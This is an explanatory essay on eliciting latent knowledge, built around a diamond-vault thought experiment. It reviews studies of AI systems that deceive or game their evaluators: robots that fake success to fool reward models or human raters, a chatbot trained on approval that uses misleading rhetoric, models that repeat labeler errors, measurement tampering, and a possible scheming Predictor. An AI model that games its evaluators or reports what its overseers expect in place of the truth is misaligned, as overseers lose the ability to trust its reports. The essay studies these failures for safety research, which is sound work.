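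Penalizing different answers to similar situations works only with a sensible measure of similarity. The predictor's internal state may not provide one. If it stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state but reverses the meaning. For the perception module, the obvious measure, similarity between sensor records, would penalize truthful answers. A quiet night and a perfectly hidden theft have identical videos and differ in a single weight reading, but a truthful module would give them different answers.

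### Separating what is true from what someone said

The most ambitious proposal extends the distinction between labels and facts to all of an AI system's training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own that would estimate how likely statements are to be true. A system that learns to imitate its training texts instead learns what people would write. The paper's example is a text containing the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", which is good evidence that somebody wrote the sentence, though the sentence may be false.

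Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. Before training, a step called *contextualization* rewrites all the data in two forms. Most sources become records of communication, such as "someone claimed *x*", with the author and date. Plain factual statements are reserved for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. A network, the *Predictor*, then learns to estimate the probability of any statement *y* in a context *x*, given a prior and the whole dataset:

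Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

Scientist AI is trained to find the underlying facts that best explain both what people said and what measurements show, according to a summary of an interview with Bengio by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, contrasts this approach with language models, which start by learning to predict the next word.

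In the vault, contextualization would produce something like this:

| Item | Form |
|---|---|
| The video | Measurement: the camera recorded these images |
| The weight | Measurement: the scale showed zero |
| The label | Claim: a labeler who watched the video wrote "safe" |
| "The diamond is on the pedestal" | Hypothesis, for the Predictor to estimate |

This approach combines the labeler model with the requirement to explain every sensor, but it uses ordinary language instead of a fixed program. An ideal Predictor with the same assumptions about the scale would reach the same 69% chance of theft. It could also consider explanations that no programmer had listed, but nobody can read its rules.

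This works only if the tags are right. If the labels were tagged as measured facts, the 20 wrong ones would again favor the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. When in doubt, they would treat most sources as claims.

Even correct tags don't determine what the hypothesis means to the network. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is a string of words, and training checks the Predictor's answer only where the data establish whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone can't fix the meaning, and they rely on the wider pattern of evidence. The Apperception Engine has the same gap, because something outside the theory has to connect the theory's symbols to words.

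Friedl and colleagues write that their impossibility results also cover non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on the Predictor. The two papers are compatible because the impossibility results rule out only certainty, while Bengio and colleagues claim only that a dangerous outcome is improbable.

They reason that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. They expect such patterns to be rare among the networks training could start from, and they design the training so that nothing rewards a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. From these assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

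The argument is more convincing against a scheming system than against a human simulator. A human simulator needs no goals, and its errors are coordinated because they all come from a single rule, "answer as a person would". A network trained on a great deal of human writing already has most of what it needs to follow that rule. It is still an open question whether human simulators are rare, and this is the same question as whether a direct translator is harder to learn than a human simulator.

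The guarantee also compares the Predictor with the best estimate that the data and the prior allow, whereas a vault owner needs to know how close the Predictor is to the true state. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

According to a summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the approach doesn't fully solve ELK: the system may withhold what it knows, but people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. In the vault example, that trust could be of little use. A Predictor that never learned to use the scale would give a 98% chance that the diamond is there whenever the video shows one. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it would miss every hidden theft.

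## Tests that tell a truthful module from a human simulator

A test that can tell a truthful module from a human simulator needs cases where the truth and the labelers' beliefs differ, and a record of the truth that doesn't come from those labelers.

The training data also affects what a test can show. If labelers marked every hidden theft in the training data "safe", a false report on a new hidden theft only confirms that the network learned its labels. A test is more informative when a truthful module and a human simulator would fit the training data equally well, because the result then shows which of the two the learning method tends to produce. No experiment described here meets all these conditions for a perception module, but several come close.

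### Robots that look successful

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. The essay *When Your AIs Deceive You* connects this case to the vault because the human evaluators saw the scene from a single angle. The robot hand is a clear example, but only an anecdote, because OpenAI gave no figures for it.

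In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a modern version of this failure. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A *reward model*, a network that scores a robot's performance from camera images and the written instruction, replaced the human evaluators. The simulator recorded which drawer had actually opened. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. Training on the reward model's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer failure rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer failure rate roughly unchanged.

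The result held on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training with the reward model, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

The reward model had looked reliable beforehand because it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85. But its AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54, which is close to guessing. The overall AUC was high because in most failures the robot achieved little, and these were easy to recognise. The same would happen in the vault, where 100 of the 120 thefts occur in plain view. A module that detects all of these but can't tell a hidden theft from a quiet night would have an AUC of (100 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 120 ≈ 0.92.

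Luo and colleagues also found a rule for predicting the damage before training. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored well above doing nothing useful, though no higher than success. In a second task, stacking cubes, they predicted which of three arrangements the robot would exploit. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

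The remedy was to redraw each video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting place, then score it again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress, and wrong-drawer failures stopped rising. But redrawing a scene requires knowing where every object is, which is what the vault's owner is trying to find out.

Better reward models may not be enough. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave a full score of 5 to a robot that was supposed to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave a 2 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

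*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. After a chatbot was trained on evaluators' approval, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, but in a shopping benchmark it also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language.

These systems all learned to produce output that a judge would approve of. A perception module doesn't control what the camera sees, so the robots are more like the planner in the original vault, which searches for actions that produce reassuring videos. One lesson from Luo and colleagues' measurements still applies to perception, which is that a test has to score hidden thefts separately because the easy cases dominate any average.

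### Networks that learn their labelers' habits

Image classifiers are closer to perception modules. They learn from labels that people wrote, and other people have since checked many of those labels.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues asked five people to judge each proposed label for the images on which models and the original labels disagreed, then combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene method. By the new labels, the best classifiers were right more often than the original labels. So a network can become more accurate than its labelers, as expected when some of their errors are random.

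The same classifiers had also learned which of several correct labels the original labeling procedure tended to produce. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would pick "desktop computer", the original label, for 29.9% of these photographs. Two of the best classifiers picked it for 71.1%.

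False labels are a better test. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabeled 31,250 ImageNet test images and rejected the original label on 2,972 that do show an object from some ImageNet category. Their published accuracies make it possible to work out how often each model repeated a rejected label:

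| Model | Main source of its categories | Repeated the rejected label | Gave a corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | General training on text and images | 38% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5 | General training on text and images | 29% | 40% |

By the original labels, EVA-02 was the most accurate of the 13 models, at 90.1%, and InternVL3.5 was eleventh, at 64.3%. On the disputed images that show a single object, InternVL3.5 came first and EVA-02 twelfth. EVA-02 can't have memorised these labels, because they belong to test images, so it probably learned from other images which mistakes ImageNet's labels tend to contain. EfficientNet-L2 repeated nearly as many label mistakes as EVA-02, although its developers had trained it to tolerate them.

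A model can match a wrong label without having learned the mistake from anyone, because wrong labels often name something that looks like the right answer, such as a similar species of snake. GPT-4o's 38% is a rough estimate of how often this happens.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) later extended the relabeling to all 50,000 test images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. On the disputed single-object images, EVA-02 was right 35.6% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time. On the undisputed ones, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%.

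Even the corrected labels aren't a fully independent record. The annotators saw suggestions from image models while they worked, which may have influenced them. They also made mistakes. When Kisel and colleagues asked them to reconsider difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs about half the time. A simulated vault avoids this problem because the simulator sets the true state.

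ImageNet's errors were also in the training data, so classifiers could lower their loss by learning them. The results are therefore evidence that networks learn predictable labeling errors, as the loss calculation implies. They don't show what a network would learn from correct labels that a truthful module and a human simulator would both predict.

A network can also learn to recognise individual contributors. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three collections of language questions written by paid workers. Adding the writer's identity to each example raised the accuracy of the language model BERT on one collection, OpenBookQA, from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could often identify the most productive writers from the text alone. Its accuracy fell by up to 23 points on OpenBookQA questions by writers absent from its training data.

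Those questions might have been harder. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a writer's examples into the training set. On two of the three collections, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that BERT had needed exposure to that writer's habits. On the third and largest collection, with 380 writers, the change was marginal.

The workers wrote both the questions and the answers, so BERT may have learned their phrasing rather than their beliefs. Developers of a vault's perception module should therefore test it on labelers and operators who took no part in training. Evaluation-conditioned training deliberately uses the same kind of information by giving the model the judge's identity.

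### Looking for the truth in the hidden layers

The experiments so far compare outputs, so they can't show whether a network computes the true state internally but outputs something else. In *probing*, researchers record a hidden layer's activity on many inputs and train a simple classifier, the *probe*, to predict some fact from that activity. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the layer carries information about that fact.

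In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, when the name was Bob, the model had to call a sum correct if its first digit was one too high. They did this for 12 kinds of question and eight language models, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

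Mallen and colleagues then trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's questions, the truth and the model's output are always the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On Bob's questions, the best probes of the middle layers mostly detected the truth, and recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between untruthful and truthful answers. When they trained the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best method still recovered 75% of the difference, with an AUC of 0.79.

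Probes of later layers sometimes followed the model's false output instead, so a probe can fail in the same way as the module it examines. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative on Alice's questions as the best one.

They also tried to flag suspicious answers without working out the correct ones. Their detector learned the normal pattern of the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on each new question. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

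These results are encouraging, but every quirky model had also trained on correct answers, and its general training had probably already taught it some arithmetic and geography. It therefore had the knowledge that the probes were meant to detect. A perception module trained only on labels based on the video might have no such knowledge.

Later work mostly keeps this advantage. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. But the model has to represent the word in some form to give useful hints.

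*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a language model a second persona that can access the model's internal states and report on them, instead of training a separate probe. *MechELK* (2026) tests a method for finding knowledge in larger language models, and its benchmarks include the quirky models.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a test closer to the vault example. They wrote short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three checks then measure the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. A robber can take the diamond and leave a rock of the same hardness, while other lines of code make the remaining two checks indicate a diamond. The true state is whether the diamond is still in the program's list of items.

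The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, in which the checks always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all three checks indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the checks on all the data, including the false results. They then looked for ways to recover the truth from the model without giving it the true state of any untrusted program.

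One method trained a probe on the trusted programs alone, much as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice's questions. Another used failed tampering, which leaves the checks in disagreement, as when the hardness check indicates a diamond and the other two don't. A probe that learns to recognise such contradictions may also recognise tampering that makes all three checks wrongly indicate a diamond. A third method removed from the hidden layer the information that best predicted the checks, then trained a probe on what was left.

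Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. It is unclear by how much, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true states, and in another that all of them did. On one of the three other datasets they built, where the task was to judge whether a piece of code was correct, no method beat the simplest baselines. On another, made of stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, some probes trained on trusted examples did worse than guessing.

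The diamond programs match the vault best of all these experiments, because their labels come from sensors that a thief can fool, and the researchers know the truth. But the language model reads a complete description of the theft, while a perception module would have to infer the theft from pixels and weight readings.

### The nearest test of a two-part system

A limited search found no experiment that trains a perception module through a fixed symbolic program on labels from people who can be fooled. The closest result is in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), which describes modules that "hallucinate" symbols. One module, trained through a program to identify leaves, reported features that weren't in the picture but led the program to the right answer. In a task with pictures of simple objects, another module got an object's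 size wrong, but the program still gave the right answer because it ignored that object. The answers in these tasks were correct, so these are reasoning shortcuts and not human simulators.

### An experiment on the vault

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A simulator would generate 10,000 training nights, in the same proportions as the original 1,000, and record each night's true state. The module would receive a short video and a weight reading, and output a probability for the single symbol "diamond in room". The program would predict "safe" or "stolen" from that probability, with an assumed label error rate of 1%. With one symbol and two labels, the program has no symmetry, so nobody could mistake a shortcut caused by the rules for a human simulator.

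A short function stands in for the labeler. It takes only the video as input and outputs "safe" whenever the video shows a diamond. The simulator can create a theft that the video doesn't show by copying the video from a night without one and setting the weight to zero.

The researchers then vary what the module learns from:

| Training condition | Hidden thefts in training | Which module the loss favors |
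|---|---|---|
| No conflict | None | Neither |
| Random errors | None, but 200 wrong labels scattered over ordinary nights | Neither |
| A few systematic errors | 1 to 20, all labeled "safe" | Human simulator, by a factor of 99 per night |
| Many systematic errors | 200, all labeled "safe" | Human simulator |
| Partial inspection | 200, half of them corrected to "stolen" | Neither |
| Full inspection | 200, all corrected to "stolen" | Truthful module |

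For the test, they take 1,000 new quiet nights and make a hidden theft from each by changing only the weight. The main score is the share of hidden thefts for which the module reports the diamond gone. They also need the false alarm rate on the matching quiet nights, since a module that always reports a theft would otherwise get a perfect score. The module's probabilities are worth keeping along with its rounded answers, because mixed labels reward hedging, as the morning labels did.

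Each condition needs perhaps 20 training runs from different random starting points, because results can vary a lot between runs, as they did for Harris and colleagues.

The no-conflict condition would show which kind of module the learning method favors when the loss does not distinguish them. If the module reports hidden thefts it never saw in training, the method favored the truth in this vault. The few-errors condition would then measure how strongly. For example, if the module starts reporting "present" after the fifth wrong label, and the network behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner, the method initially favored the truth by a factor of between 99^4 and 99^5. A switch after the first wrong label would mean it had almost no initial preference. If the module never switches, it may be memorizing the wrong labels or failing to fit them, and its training loss on those nights would show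 which.

But the module might be truthful only because the scale's number is easier to learn from than the video. The researchers can check this by swapping the sensors' roles, so that labelers see only the weight and the thief leaves a stone that weighs as much as the diamond but looks different on video. If the module follows the scale in both versions, it is using the easier sensor and was truthful in the first version by luck. The researchers could also replace the weight with a noisy vibration recording that the network has to learn to interpret.

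If the module reports "present" on hidden thefts in the no-conflict condition, labels that are always right aren't enough to make it truthful, even when the system is very small. If it gives probabilities near 50%, or if training runs disagree, training hasn't reliably produced either behavior, and the module's answers in a real vault would depend on chance details of training.

The random-errors condition is a control, and the module should do about as well there as with no errors. If 200 random mistakes do as much harm as 200 hidden thefts labeled "safe", something is wrong with the loss calculation or the training.

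This small program does little more than pass the symbol on, so a plain network trained on the same labels should behave the same way. To test whether a program can help, the researchers can add a rule that also predicts later weight readings, with the same 1% error rate. When a hidden theft is labeled "safe", one such reading exactly balances the label, so the loss favors neither report. With two readings, the truthful report should have the lower loss. If the module still outputs "present" then, the program's rules provide less protection than expected from the mathematics.

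### Withheld or never learned

The researchers can test whether a module that fails to report hidden thefts still represents them internally. They freeze the trained module and fit two probes to each of its hidden layers. They train the first probe on hidden thefts labeled with their true states, to see whether the layer contains the information at all. They train the second only on quiet nights and thefts in plain view, to see whether someone without a record of hidden thefts could recover the information. They test both probes on new hidden thefts.

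A successful probe isn't enough to show that the module has learned to represent the theft. The weight reading is one of the module's inputs, and an early layer may pass it along. A probe could then find every hidden theft in a network that had learned nothing, just as it could from the scale reading alone. Researchers therefore need to compare these probes with probes of the raw inputs and of an untrained network with the same architecture. The vibration recording also helps, because a simple probe should have trouble extracting the weight from it directly.

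| Probe trained on hidden thefts | Probe trained on ordinary nights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No better than the comparison probes | Fails | The module never learned to detect the theft, or represents it in a form the probe can't read |
| Clearly better | Fails | The module represents the theft, but the second probe has learned to predict the labelers' belief |
| Clearly better | Succeeds | The module withholds what it has worked out, and people could recover it without examples of hidden thefts |

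A module trained only on labels should match the first row. A module pretrained on sensor readings, including readings from nights when a screen comes down, should match one of the other two rows.

The researchers can also check whether the module uses the information that a probe finds. They replace the relevant part of a hidden layer's activity on a theft night with the same part's activity on the matching quiet night. If the pretrained module then predicts a diamond behind the screen instead of an empty pedestal, it was using that information to represent the theft. If its predictions stay the same, the probe may have found a trace of the weight reading that the module doesn't use.

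Human labelers could later replace the labeler function. They would watch the simulated videos without seeing the weight or the true state. The researchers would first measure which screens fool them. Unlike the function, people disagree with one another and become suspicious after a few tricks, so their errors would be harder for a module to learn. The simulator would still supply the true state for scoring every hidden theft.
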